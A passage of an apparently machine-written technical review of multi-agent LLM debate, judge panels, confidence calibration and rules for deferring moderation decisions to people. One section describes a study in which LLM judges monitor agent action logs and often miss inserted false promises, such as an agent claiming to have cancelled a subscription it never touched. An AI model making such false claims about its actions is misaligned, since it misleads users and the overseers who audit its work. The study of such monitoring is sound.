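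The debate still rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Cheng and colleagues found that some solutions were too difficult to check, that agents sometimes raised false mathematical objections, and that some answers had mixed evidence. This is consistent with refuting a solution being easier than confirming it, since an agent can refute a solution with one bad step but has to follow all of it to confirm it. The acceptance rule adds to the problem because the system rejects an answer if three of the five agents choose "insufficient", even though that option was meant to stop doubt from counting as disproof.

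Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the full system, including its larger number of calls, but they did not test repeated verdicts by the single judge. If the judge decided each case 25 times, with each verdict as accurate as its average and all mistakes independent, a majority vote would accept almost no wrong answers and reject about 41% of the correct ones. This is close to what the debate achieved. Whether voting could match debate in practice depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent.

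### Misses that every vote shares

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found that repeated verdicts from one model on records of an AI agent's actions can share nearly all their mistakes. The agent works at a simulated customer-support desk. A script first handles each case correctly, and a program then inserts one fault, so the right label is known. The test set has 300 faulty records and 100 clean ones. A fault is "silent" if the customer still gets the right refund or referral, for example when the agent pays a correct refund without first checking that the customer is eligible.

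The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, saw the full record and was told to check each step. With one call per record, it caught 134 of the 175 silent faults and raised no false alarms. A majority vote over three calls caught 133, with one false alarm, and took 30.2 seconds per record instead of 10.4.

Every silent fault that the single call missed was a false promise added to the agent's final reply. In one record, the reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge went through all six steps and approved the record with a confidence of 0.92. Comparing the promise with the record would have shown whether it was false. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 false promises, and on 32 of those 42, none of the three calls had flagged the record. Flagging a record when any one call objected would have caught 18 of the 50 instead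 of 8.

Changing the instructions helped much more with another kind of fault, in which the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. Given the same records, the judge caught all 50 of these faults when told to check each step, but only 6 when told to judge the final reply. A challenger told to compare every sentence of the reply with the record might catch the false promises too. Mohammadi tested neither that check nor a debate, and the results come from one small model and four invented promises.

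Mohammadi also avoids the problem with F2 by comparing the judge's flag rate on faulty records with its flag rate on the clean records they were made from. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It could not have detected any of them, because its input was the same as for the clean records, which it flagged just as often. An 8-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 of 0.85 by flagging 397 of the 400 records.

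Mistakes that models share also limit what a vote can add. If *K* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, their combined verdicts carry about as much information as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which reduces nine judges to about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation can never raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, or 4.8 and 2.6 in these two cases.

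In that second study, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, and no voting rule could have recovered the right answer on those items. Voting can improve accuracy very little even when the judges are good. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three different models reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Cheng and colleagues gave their five agents different checks, which may have made them less likely than five identical judges to make the same mistakes. They did not report how often the agents failed on the same answer, so we can't tell from the experiment how much this helped.

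### Checks that need an outside source

Different instructions can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. Ji concludes from the study of claim-checking panels that reliable gains may require different models or different evidence. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tries different evidence in a system that looks for wrong terms in clinical notes, such as "methotrexate" (an immune suppressant) where the patient needs "metformin" (a diabetes drug). A spell-checker accepts both words, so finding the error requires medical knowledge.

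Two expert agents read the note. One receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD, a consumer health site. Each treats the note as correct unless it finds an obvious, clinically significant substitution. If it does, it must name the wrong term and propose a replacement. The experts see each other's arguments and reply only if they disagree on the verdict or on either term.

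A judge then reads the arguments and further passages from both sources, but not the note itself. You et al. withhold the note to keep the judge from forming its own bias, but the note contains the decisive detail, such as the patient's diabetes.

A final safety layer can change the judge's verdict. It clears any flagged note for which neither expert supplied a pair of terms, and it restores the flag if both experts independently found an error and supplied valid pairs. Five more rules are meant to clear common false alarms, such as a description of a side effect. As described, they can never take effect, because they apply only to flagged notes without a pair of terms, which the first rule has already cleared.

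The test set has 597 notes, 311 of which contain an error that medical experts inserted. The table gives results for GPT-4o with a few labelled examples in its instructions, and the last column gives the separation without those examples. False-positive rates and separations are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Separation | Separation without examples |
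|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic passages | 28% | 11% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| One agent with WebMD passages | 30% | 9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Debate without retrieval | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| BLUEmed | 64% | 25% | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Debate without sources flagged most notes, whether or not they had an error, and was worse at telling the two groups apart than a single agent with retrieved passages. BLUEmed, which combines retrieval and debate, did better than either method alone, which You and colleagues take as evidence that the two complement each other.

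That may be right, but debate isn't the only difference between the full system and a single agent with retrieval. The full system also has a second source, the judge's own passages and the safety layer, and it makes four to six model calls per note. You et al. didn't test the system without the safety layer, which mostly removes flags and could explain much of the fall in false alarms. They also didn't test one agent with both sources. The results therefore show that sources helped the debate, perhaps with some help from the safety layer, but not how much the debate helped an agent that already had sources.

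The rule about pairs of terms may also cause BLUEmed to miss some errors. Almost a third of the errors in the test set concern how doctors managed the patient, and a reviewer can't always correct such an error by replacing one term with another. The BLUEmed paper doesn't report recall by error type, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The system's accuracy also depended heavily on the model. With examples, accuracy was 69% for GPT-4o but only 61% for the newer GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 69% without examples to 54% with them. GPT-5.2 may have scored lower because the safety layer extracts terms by matching patterns in the experts' text, which may suit one model's phrasing better than another's. BLUEmed costs about $0.04 per note but missed more than a third of the errors, so You and colleagues recommend using it to flag notes for a clinician to review, not to decide on its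 own.

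## Is the confidence reported after a debate calibrated?

In the ibuprofen review, the judge returned "violation" with a confidence of 0.8. An operator can check such a figure only against labelled cases, and agents who took part in the debate often report confidence that is too high.

### How confidence rises without new evidence

Suppose three agents read the message about the four-day headache, and each gives "violation" a probability of 0.7. If each agent had found separate evidence, their agreement would justify a confidence of 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or 0.93. If all three relied on the same two words, "that headache", there is only one piece of evidence, and their confidence should stay at 0.7. An agent that counts its peers' agreement as independent support will move to 0.93 in both cases.

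Debate makes this mistake easier to make. After one round, an observation by one agent may appear in every agent's argument, and after two rounds the transcript may contain it five or six times. An agent that rereads the transcript sees a lot of support for the label that all comes from one source.

Arguing for a side can raise confidence further. A defender told to support "violation" spends its turns collecting reasons for that label, so its own one-sided arguments are part of the text it reads when the system asks for its confidence.

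Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured this in debates only one side could win, where overconfidence is easy to prove because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. Ten models, all released by spring 2025, held 60 policy debates of three rounds and privately rated their chance of winning. The average rating rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, so the two sides' final ratings added up to about 167%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. Even when a model debated an identical copy and had been told that its chance was exactly 50%, its rating rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Some changes to the instructions reduced the rise but did not explain it.

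A debater's chance of winning differs from the chance that its label is right, because a debater with a strong case for a wrong label could reasonably expect to win. The two sides also cannot both reasonably expect to win the same debate. An operator therefore has little reason to trust the confidence of an agent that was assigned a side.

### Later evidence from other kinds of debate

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer models, but several later studies recorded confidence in debates where agents could change their answers. *CRAwDAD* (2025) paired the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions about cause and effect. A model usually became much more confident after the other persuaded it, and its confidence did not fall when it kept its answer despite criticism. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%.

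A rise in confidence is justified if the answers also improve. In the same study, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. The net benefit also depends on how many right answers the debate made wrong.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared how confidence changed in debates that ended with right and wrong answers. Their agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and worked on tasks such as medical questions, finance and ethics. Confidence rose by 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and by 5.5 points when it was right. A large rise may therefore be a warning sign, although confidence may also start lower in debates that end with a wrong answer and so have more room to rise.

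In the same study, evidence seemed to matter more than discussion. Giving agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. A language model labeled which debates had early agreement, and its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well.

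Some of this overconfidence occurs without debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with a baseline in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing any others, and agents were overconfident in both settings. The most extreme case was a Ministral model that reported an average confidence of 98.1% after debate on hard arithmetic problems and was right on 14.4% of them. Debate also made confidence less informative. On hard exam questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points after debate. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every agent reported exactly the same confidence, so a system could not have used confidence to choose between their answers.

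The second-round confidence of Ji's GPT-5.5 Chat agents, the newest in this group, correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence but only 0.10 with being right.

### What judges report

Judges have no side to defend, and their confidence changes differently from that of debaters. In the debates about little-known scientific developments, Carro and colleagues found that model judges' confidence stayed flat or fell slightly after they read the exchange, but it still did not track accuracy. In panels of identical models, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone held a wrong one, even when the correct judges had been more confident.

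People may instead be underconfident. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people to judge answers about stories they could not read. The judges' Brier scores were better after a debate than after advice from one side, but they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Carro and colleagues add that people who started with low confidence gained more from debate than those who started with high confidence. An operator who uses both people and models as judges will therefore need a separate correction for each.

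### Combining two agents' confidences

Without a judge, the system has to calculate its confidence in the final verdict from what the agents report. Elahi and colleagues tested a rule that returns the answer of whichever agent is more confident after the debate, using their 30 pairs of open models. Its weighted F1 was within one point of plain debate's on all five data sets, so it had about the same losses as plain debate on the tasks that depend most on interpretation.

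Calibrating agents' confidence scores before they exchange them does not clearly help either. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) let agents see one another's confidence, with and without calibration. Accuracy was sometimes as high or slightly higher without calibration.

Elahi and colleagues propose a different method, which uses each agent's answers from before and after the exchange. They measure confidence in two ways. The first averages three of the agent's ratings of its own certainty, each from 0 to 10. The second takes the average probability of the tokens in the answer and subtracts the probability that the model would give that answer without seeing the question. They then convert each confidence into a probability using a curve fitted to labelled validation cases.

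The next steps use log-odds. For a confidence *c*, the log-odds are ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is 0 at 0.5, 0.85 at 0.7 and 1.39 at 0.8.

A gate first selects either an agent's initial answer or its post-debate answer. It selects the post-debate answer only if the exchange raised the agent's log-odds by more than a threshold, which the system learns from the validation cases. Suppose an agent answers "harmless" with a confidence of 0.6, then answers "violation" with 0.75 after reading the other agent's reasoning. Its log-odds rise by 0.69, from 0.41 to 1.10. The gate would select "violation" at a threshold of 0.5 and "harmless" at a threshold of 1.

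The gate treats a rise in confidence as a sign that the debate helped, but Pitre and colleagues found larger rises in debates that ended in a wrong answer. Calibrating the confidences first should remove a general inflation in confidence after debate. But if the largest rises still tend to accompany wrong answers, the gate will select some of those answers.

In a variant of the method, one agent starts much more confident than the other. Only the less confident agent then reads the other's reasoning, and the same gate applies.

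The system next fuses the two answers that remain. If the agents agree, it adds their log-odds and converts the sum back to a probability. For confidences *c*₁ and *c*₂ this gives

*c*₁*c*₂/(*c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)).

If two agents have confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.56 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.06. The fused confidence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

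If the agents disagree, the system takes the more confident agent's label and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger to get the log-odds of the fused confidence. For example, if the first agent's confidence is 0.8 and the second's is 0.7, the chance that only the first is right is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The fused confidence is then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

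These formulas are exact when there are two labels and the agents' errors are independent. With four possible answers, as in the exam questions, two agents can disagree and both be wrong, so 0.63 would be too high even if their errors were independent.

### The discount for dependence

Agents that have read each other's reasoning are not independent, so adding their log-odds counts shared evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the fused log-odds by a discount *w* between 0 and 1, which they also fit on validation cases. The median *w* was 0.65.

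| First agent 0.8, second agent 0.7 | Fused log-odds | Confidence if independent | Confidence with *w* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Different labels | 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

If the second agent had only copied the first, its agreement would add nothing and the right figure would be 0.80. The discounted figure is 0.81, so at the median discount the second agent's agreement adds only one percentage point in this example.

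The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 fits, so fused confidence was almost always too high without it. Dependence is a likely cause, but the discount would also correct for other causes. For example, the gate is more likely to select a post-debate answer when its confidence has risen, so it selects some answers whose confidence is too high by chance. The dependence may also have existed before the debate, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Fitting the discount to the agents' first answers as well would show how much of the dependence came from the debate.

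The discount cut the average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with self-reported confidence. It hardly affected the ranking of verdicts, because multiplying all log-odds by the same positive number keeps their order. In the example, both confidences move towards 0.5, but the case on which the agents agree still ranks higher. AUARC changed by at most 0.0015 in any setting.

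The discount would therefore barely change which cases a person reviews if an operator sends them the least confident tenth of verdicts. If the operator instead sends every verdict below 0.85, the discount would add cases, including the one whose confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

The discount is mathematically the same as temperature scaling, a standard calibration step that divides all log-odds by one fitted number. When *w* is 0.65, that number is 1.54. Applying temperature scaling to the undiscounted confidence gave nearly the same ECE, so an operator who already calibrates the system's final output will gain almost nothing from a separate discount.

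### Did the debate improve the confidence?

The table gives averages over the five data sets, calculated from the published results, for confidence from token probabilities. The AUARC column shows the change in percentage points from the better single agent in each pair. "Weighted vote" is another method from the same study. It gives a learned weight to each of the four answers and adds up the weighted log-odds for each label.

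| Method | AUARC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on every case | +0.15 | 0.029 | 0.221 |
| Debate only where first answers differ | +4.49 | 0.062 | 0.213 |
| Weighted vote | +6.85 | 0.195 | 0.252 |
| Gated fusion, no discount | +7.48 | 0.100 | 0.215 |
| Gated fusion with discount | +7.48 | 0.055 | 0.206 |

Gated fusion with the discount has the best Brier score and ties for the best AUARC, but plain debate has the lowest ECE. Plain debate fits one agent's confidence to labelled cases and reports the result without further changes. This keeps the average gap between confidence and accuracy small, but the reported confidence still doesn't distinguish wrong verdicts from correct ones well.

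Fusion beat the single agent on AUARC for all 30 pairs with token probabilities and for 26 with self-reported confidence. On disagreements, its median lead over debate was 2.4 points with token probabilities and 2.2 points with self-reported confidence. Fusion's weighted F1 stayed close to the single agent's, and the largest average loss was about 1 point.

AUARC can also rise because a system gives more right answers, so it doesn't measure ranking alone. Some of the single agents were also easy to beat. On BoolQ, Gemma 2-9B had an F1 of 0.77 but an AUARC of only 0.47 with token probabilities. Removing answers at random would have given an AUARC near the model's accuracy, so Gemma tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

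The most important baseline is fusion without debate, in which Elahi and colleagues applied the fusion formulas to the agents' first answers, before either had read the other's reasoning. With token probabilities, debate and gating added a median of 0.08 points of AUARC, which was not significant, and almost nothing to the Brier score. With self-reported confidence, they added a small but significant 0.45 points of AUARC. The paper describes fusion without debate as significantly less effective, but its table supports this only for self-reported confidence. Nearly all of the benefit came from consulting a second model and combining the two confidence scores, which an operator can do without a debate.

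On hate speech, the task closest to moderation, discounted fusion had a Brier score of 0.237 with token probabilities and 0.234 with self-reported confidence. These scores are only slightly better than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every verdict a confidence of 0.5. The validation cases came from the same collections as the test cases, so the fitted curves and discounts might be less accurate on live traffic.

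### Calibration by deliberation

Deliberation improved calibration in an earlier study, *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), in which agents shared their answers, confidences and reasoning in a simulated group discussion and then revised them.

*Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to questions about images. Four small vision-language models first answer with different instructions, and the system groups matching answers into "stances". It then randomly assigns these stances to a second group of agents, all running on Phi-4-multimodal, with more agents for stances that had more support in the first stage. The agents write arguments and rate one another's. Each then reads one supporting and one opposing argument and gives a final answer. The majority answer wins, and its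 confidence is the average token-based confidence of the agents that chose it.

The test sets were ScienceQA, which contains school science questions, and the yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, which covers medical scans. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| System | ScienceQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision alone | 67.2%, 0.335 | 47.0%, 0.232 |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 71.0%, 0.398 | 59.4%, 0.375 |
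| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 69.7%, 0.302 | 69.0%, 0.295 |
| Phi-4-multimodal alone | 76.0%, 0.574 | 58.0%, 0.134 |
| Debate | 72.8%, 0.270 | 65.7%, 0.146 |
| Debate with specially trained agents | 76.1%, 0.055 | 68.2%, 0.098 |

Pandey and colleagues emphasise that ECE on VQA-RAD fell from 0.375 for Gemma alone to 0.146 after debate. But Phi-4 alone was slightly better calibrated than the debate on those questions, and on each dataset, one of the single models was more accurate than the debate.

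The debate's ECE on ScienceQA is 0.270, close to the highest value that overconfidence alone could produce. The debate is right 72.8% of the time and can't be more than 100% confident, so that limit is 0.272. An ECE of 0.270 would fit a system that is almost certain of every answer, although a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence could also produce it. Phi-4's ECE of 0.574 is far above its own limit of 0.24, so that model must often have been underconfident.

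The large improvement on ScienceQA came from training. Pandey and colleagues added a term to the training loss that grows when a model is confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. If *p* is the model's highest probability and *r* is the probability it gives to the right answer, the term is *r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*. Gemma trained with this term and a focal loss had an ECE of 0.058 without any debate. A debate that started with agents trained this way had an ECE of 0.055, so debate added almost nothing. On VQA-RAD, the ECE was 0.137 without debate and 0.098 with it, so debate may have helped more there. But applying a standard correction to the untrained debate's output gave 0.041, and training the agents with focal loss alone gave 0.073, both better than the 0.098 from debate with the new loss.

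The new term is less suitable for ambiguous cases. It approximates the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If a model is right on 60% of a group of cases and always states a confidence *p*, that average is 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p* = 0.6 − 0.2*p*. This is smallest when *p* is 1, so the model minimizes the term by claiming certainty. The Brier score on the same cases is lowest when *p* is 0.6. The other part of the loss may counteract the incentive to claim certainty, and both test sets have one accepted answer per question. But the Brier score is the better choice for an operator who wants confidence to reflect real disagreement.

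### Confidence in the arguments

A judge may also want to know whether an argument is sound, and its token probabilities might help. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this on essay scoring in *The Confident Liar*, a student research workshop paper. A "constructor" argues that the essay meets a criterion, and an "auditor" challenges the argument, roles similar to a defender and a challenger. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini flagged arguments with a serious failure, such as an invented quotation or a contradiction.

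Token probabilities separated failed arguments from the others better for the constructor (AUROC 0.804) than for the auditor (0.634). Confidence also correlated more strongly with GPT-5-mini's ratings of argument quality for the constructor (0.34 on average) than for the auditor (0.18). In the middle of a response, the auditor's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the constructor's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic can choose from more lines of argument, which would make its words harder to predict even when the criticism is good.

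A system that weighted arguments by these probabilities could therefore favour the defender for reasons unrelated to quality, and would be worse at recognising a bad objection.

Both AUROC values are probably too high. For each value, Keramati and colleagues tried many confidence measures, took the result of the best one on each of two sets of essays, and averaged the two results. They used only one older model for the agents and one model to flag failures. The reported results also cover only argument quality, so they do not show whether low confidence in an argument predicts a wrong final score.

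## When should the system decide, and when should a person?

The simplest rule for ending a debate is to accept the answer once every agent agrees. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) tested how safe this is with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models separately answered 4,158 exam questions, most with ten options, and then discussed each one for three more rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions and ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 469 of those (23.9%). They were also unanimously wrong at the end on 117 questions where they had agreed from the start. In total, the models ended in agreement on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of them, about one in seven.

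Wrong consensus followed 34.8% of the initial disputes in law and 12.1% of those in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to social reinforcement, but models may also settle on a wrong answer by thinking again. On engineering questions, DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy from 58.4% to 78.3% by reviewing its own answers without other models, while the debate reached 80.0%. Whatever the cause, an operator who accepts every unanimous answer cannot identify the wrong ones.

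### Stopping when the results settle

Another rule is to stop when further rounds no longer change the results. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran debates among seven copies of a model for up to ten rounds. After each round, they counted how many judges were right on each question in a data set.

The statistical model gives each question its own probability that a judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution across questions, so the number of correct judges follows a beta-binomial distribution. The model mixes two such distributions, so it can have one peak for questions that the judges mostly get right and another for questions that they mostly get wrong. After each round, the system fits the mixture again and measures the largest gap between the new cumulative curve and the previous one (the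 Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If 34% of questions had a success probability below one half in the last round and 31% do now, the gap at that point is 0.03. The debate stops when the largest gap is below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after ten rounds. The paper says the rule took fewer rounds than a fixed limit of three, but its table for Gemini 2.0 Flash shows four to eight rounds and a gain of no more than 0.6 points.

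A settled distribution can include many wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to compare, debates soon ended with either all seven judges right or all seven wrong, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash finished with 68.1% accuracy, so almost a third of its verdicts were wrong. The rule also can't run on a new case, because counting correct judges requires the true label. An operator could use it on labelled cases to choose a number of rounds, but not to decide which verdicts to trust. Even in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, debate on an individual case ended as soon as the judges were unanimous.

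### Conformal Social Choice

Wang and colleagues' Conformal Social Choice (April 2026) adds a decision step after the debate. Each agent gives a probability for every label, and the system averages the agents' probabilities for each label. If three agents give "violation" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Unlike the fusion method of Elahi and colleagues, averaging does not treat agreement as extra evidence.

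The operator also needs a calibration set of cases with known labels that the same agents have debated in the same way. Each calibration case gets a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of its correct label, so a confident right answer scores near 0 and a confident error scores near 1. The operator chooses an acceptable miss rate, α, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* calibration cases, the conformal threshold *q* is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, that is the 95th smallest score.

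For a new case, the system forms a set of all labels whose pooled probability is at least 1 − *q*. If the set has one label, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person decides and can see which labels remain plausible. If the set is empty, the case goes to full manual review.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. In the example, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than *q*, in which case the set contains the correct label. The agents' probabilities need not be well calibrated, though bad probabilities make the sets larger.

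The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, but Wang and colleagues let the system act at the first round in which the set has one label. The guarantee does not cover this stopping rule, because a confident error in any of several rounds could trigger an action.

With a 95% target, the sets contained the correct answer in 93.0% to 97.6% of cases, depending on the dataset and round. In 480 of the 586 cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer (81.9%), the set still had more than one label after the last round, so the system would have sent those cases to a person. Under the policy of acting as soon as a round left only one label in the set, the system sent about 37% of all questions to a person, ranging from 2% in mathematics to 94% in law.

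The next table compares several rules on the questions on which the agents ended up agreeing. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last row, calculated from the same data, shows a simpler rule that sends a case to a person if the agents' first answers differed.

| Rule | Unanimous errors sent to a person (of 586) | Unanimous right answers sent to a person (of 3,434) |
|---|---|---|
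| Conformal set, 95% target | 480 (82%) | 1,095 (32%) |
| Top pooled probability below 0.95 | 465 (79%) | 920 (27%) |
| Top pooled probability below a tuned cutoff | 467 (80%) | 1,150 (34%) |
| Entropy above a tuned cutoff | 469 (80%) | 1,205 (35%) |
| First answers differed | 469 (80%) | 1,356 to 1,494 (39% to 44%) |

A fixed cutoff of 0.95, which needs no calibration data, caught 15 fewer errors than the conformal set and sent about 175 fewer correct answers to a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple cutoffs do about as well, and claim only that their method adds the guarantee and the list of remaining labels. Checking whether the first answers differed creates more work for reviewers, but it needs only three model calls per question, compared with twelve for the other rules.

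The share of unanimous errors flagged was 82% overall, but it varied widely by subject. In law, the conformal set flagged 97.5% of the unanimous errors and 95.9% of the unanimous right answers, which is nearly the same as sending everything to a person. The threshold was 0.997, so the system could act only if every other answer had a pooled probability below 0.3%. In mathematics, it flagged just 11.4% of the unanimous errors, because the agents were nearly as confident in those as in their right answers.

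Debate made a stricter guarantee harder to use. With a 99% target, the average set for chemistry questions grew from 7.1 labels before debate to 8.3 after. As the agents became more confident, they assigned the correct answer a probability close to zero on the questions they still got wrong. Those few cases set the threshold, so the system had to keep almost every label to meet the target.

### With two labels, the set becomes a band

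Moderation usually has only two labels. Suppose calibration gives *q* = 0.7, so a label stays in the set if its pooled probability is at least 0.3. If "violation" has probability *p*, "harmless" has 1 − *p*, and both stay in the set when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The system sends every case in that band to a person and decides "harmless" below it and "violation" above it. If *q* is below 0.5, the band instead contains the cases where neither label stays in the set. With *q* = 0.4, for example, a label needs a probability of at least 0.6, and neither label reaches that when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

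In both cases the method amounts to a band of scores around 0.5, and calibration sets only the band's width. A reviewer learns nothing from the list of remaining labels, since it can only be "violation or harmless". Wang and colleagues note this loss of information for tasks with few options.

The centre of the band can also be wrong. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff should be 0.2. With a band from 0.3 to 0.7, the system would pass a message with *p* = 0.25 without review, even though 0.25 is above the cutoff.

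A band based on costs avoids this. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss 4 and a human review 0.2, and suppose reviewers get 10% of both violations and harmless cases wrong. If *p* is a reliable probability, passing the message has an expected cost of 4*p* and blocking it costs 1 − *p*. A review costs

0.2 + 0.1 × (4*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.3*p*.

This option has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.08 and 0.54. The band now includes the operator's boundary of 0.2 and extends further above it than below. It also includes the ibuprofen message, at 0.52, but still excludes the message about the user's kidneys, at 0.04.

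### What an average guarantee leaves out

A 95% coverage guarantee allows errors in 5% of cases, and all of those errors could be missed violations. If 5% of cases are violations, a system that labels every case "harmless" has 95% coverage but catches no violations.

The conformal procedure can itself produce such a system. Suppose 40 of 1,000 calibration cases are violations, and the agents give each case a violation probability of 0.04. The 960 harmless cases then have scores of 0.04, and the 40 violations have scores of 0.96. For a 95% target, *q* is the 951st smallest score, which is 0.04. A label therefore needs a probability of at least 0.96 to stay in the set, and only "harmless" reaches it. The system passes all 40 violations without review, and coverage is 96%.

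The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. The operator takes only the labelled violations, calculates their scores and sets a threshold for the label "violation" from those alone. A second threshold, for "harmless", comes from the harmless cases. For at least 95% of new violations, "violation" will then be in the set, so the system will either flag the case or send it to a person. (This guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and it still requires new violations to resemble the labelled ones.)

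With 199 labelled violations, for example, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, which belongs to the violation with the tenth-lowest pooled probability. If that probability is 0.03, "violation" stays in the set for every case with a pooled probability of at least 0.03. The kidneys message, at 0.04, would therefore go to a person.

This approach requires more human review. In a stream of 100,000 items with 1,000 violations, if a tenth of the harmless items score 0.03 or higher, about 9,900 harmless items will have "violation" in their sets, and most will probably need a review. If the calibration data contain fewer than 19 violations, the system can meet a 95% guarantee only by putting "violation" in every set. When one item in a hundred is a violation, finding 19 in a random sample means labeling about 1,900 items.

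Even a guarantee for each class holds only on average, so the system might catch every obvious violation and miss every subtle one if subtle ones make up less than 5% of violations. Separate calibration on subtle violations would help, but someone has to find and label them first. For ambiguous cases, if the calibration labels are majority votes, the guarantee is only that the method will include the majority's answer, which may not be the right one.

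### A budget for wrong actions

In June 2026, a team with several of the same members proposed another method in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The operator sets a budget, which is the largest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. After each round, the system either acts or continues the debate. If it hasn't acted by the end of the last round, it hands the case to a person.

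To decide, the system summarises the debate by the highest pooled probability and its lead over the second highest. It then finds the labelled cases with the most similar values and calculates the share on which the agents' leading answer was right. It subtracts two corrections from that share, one for the differences between those cases and the new one, and one for the sample size. With 512 similar cases, the sample-size correction is 0.077. If the agents were right on 97% of those cases and the other correction is 0.02, the system has a lower bound of about 0.87 on its chance of being right. It calculates this bound using the 128, 256 and 512 most similar cases and keeps the highest result.

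The system acts if the bound is high enough for the budget. Wang and colleagues reserve 3 percentage points of the budget for failures of the calibration sample and 2 for information the two numbers leave out. With a budget of 15%, 10 points remain, so the system acts when its lower bound is at least 0.90. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this guarantee depends on assumptions the operator cannot fully verify, including that the two corrections and the reserved 2 points are large enough.

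The experiments used the same three models and four rounds. The table shows the four data sets that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for the method.

| Data set | Error rate if the system always answers after the last round | Budget | Cases acted on | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
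| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget. This is a weak test, because every budget exceeds the error rate of a system that never defers. They also used training data to choose each budget so that the method would use at most about 10% of it. Low usage on the test data is therefore unsurprising.

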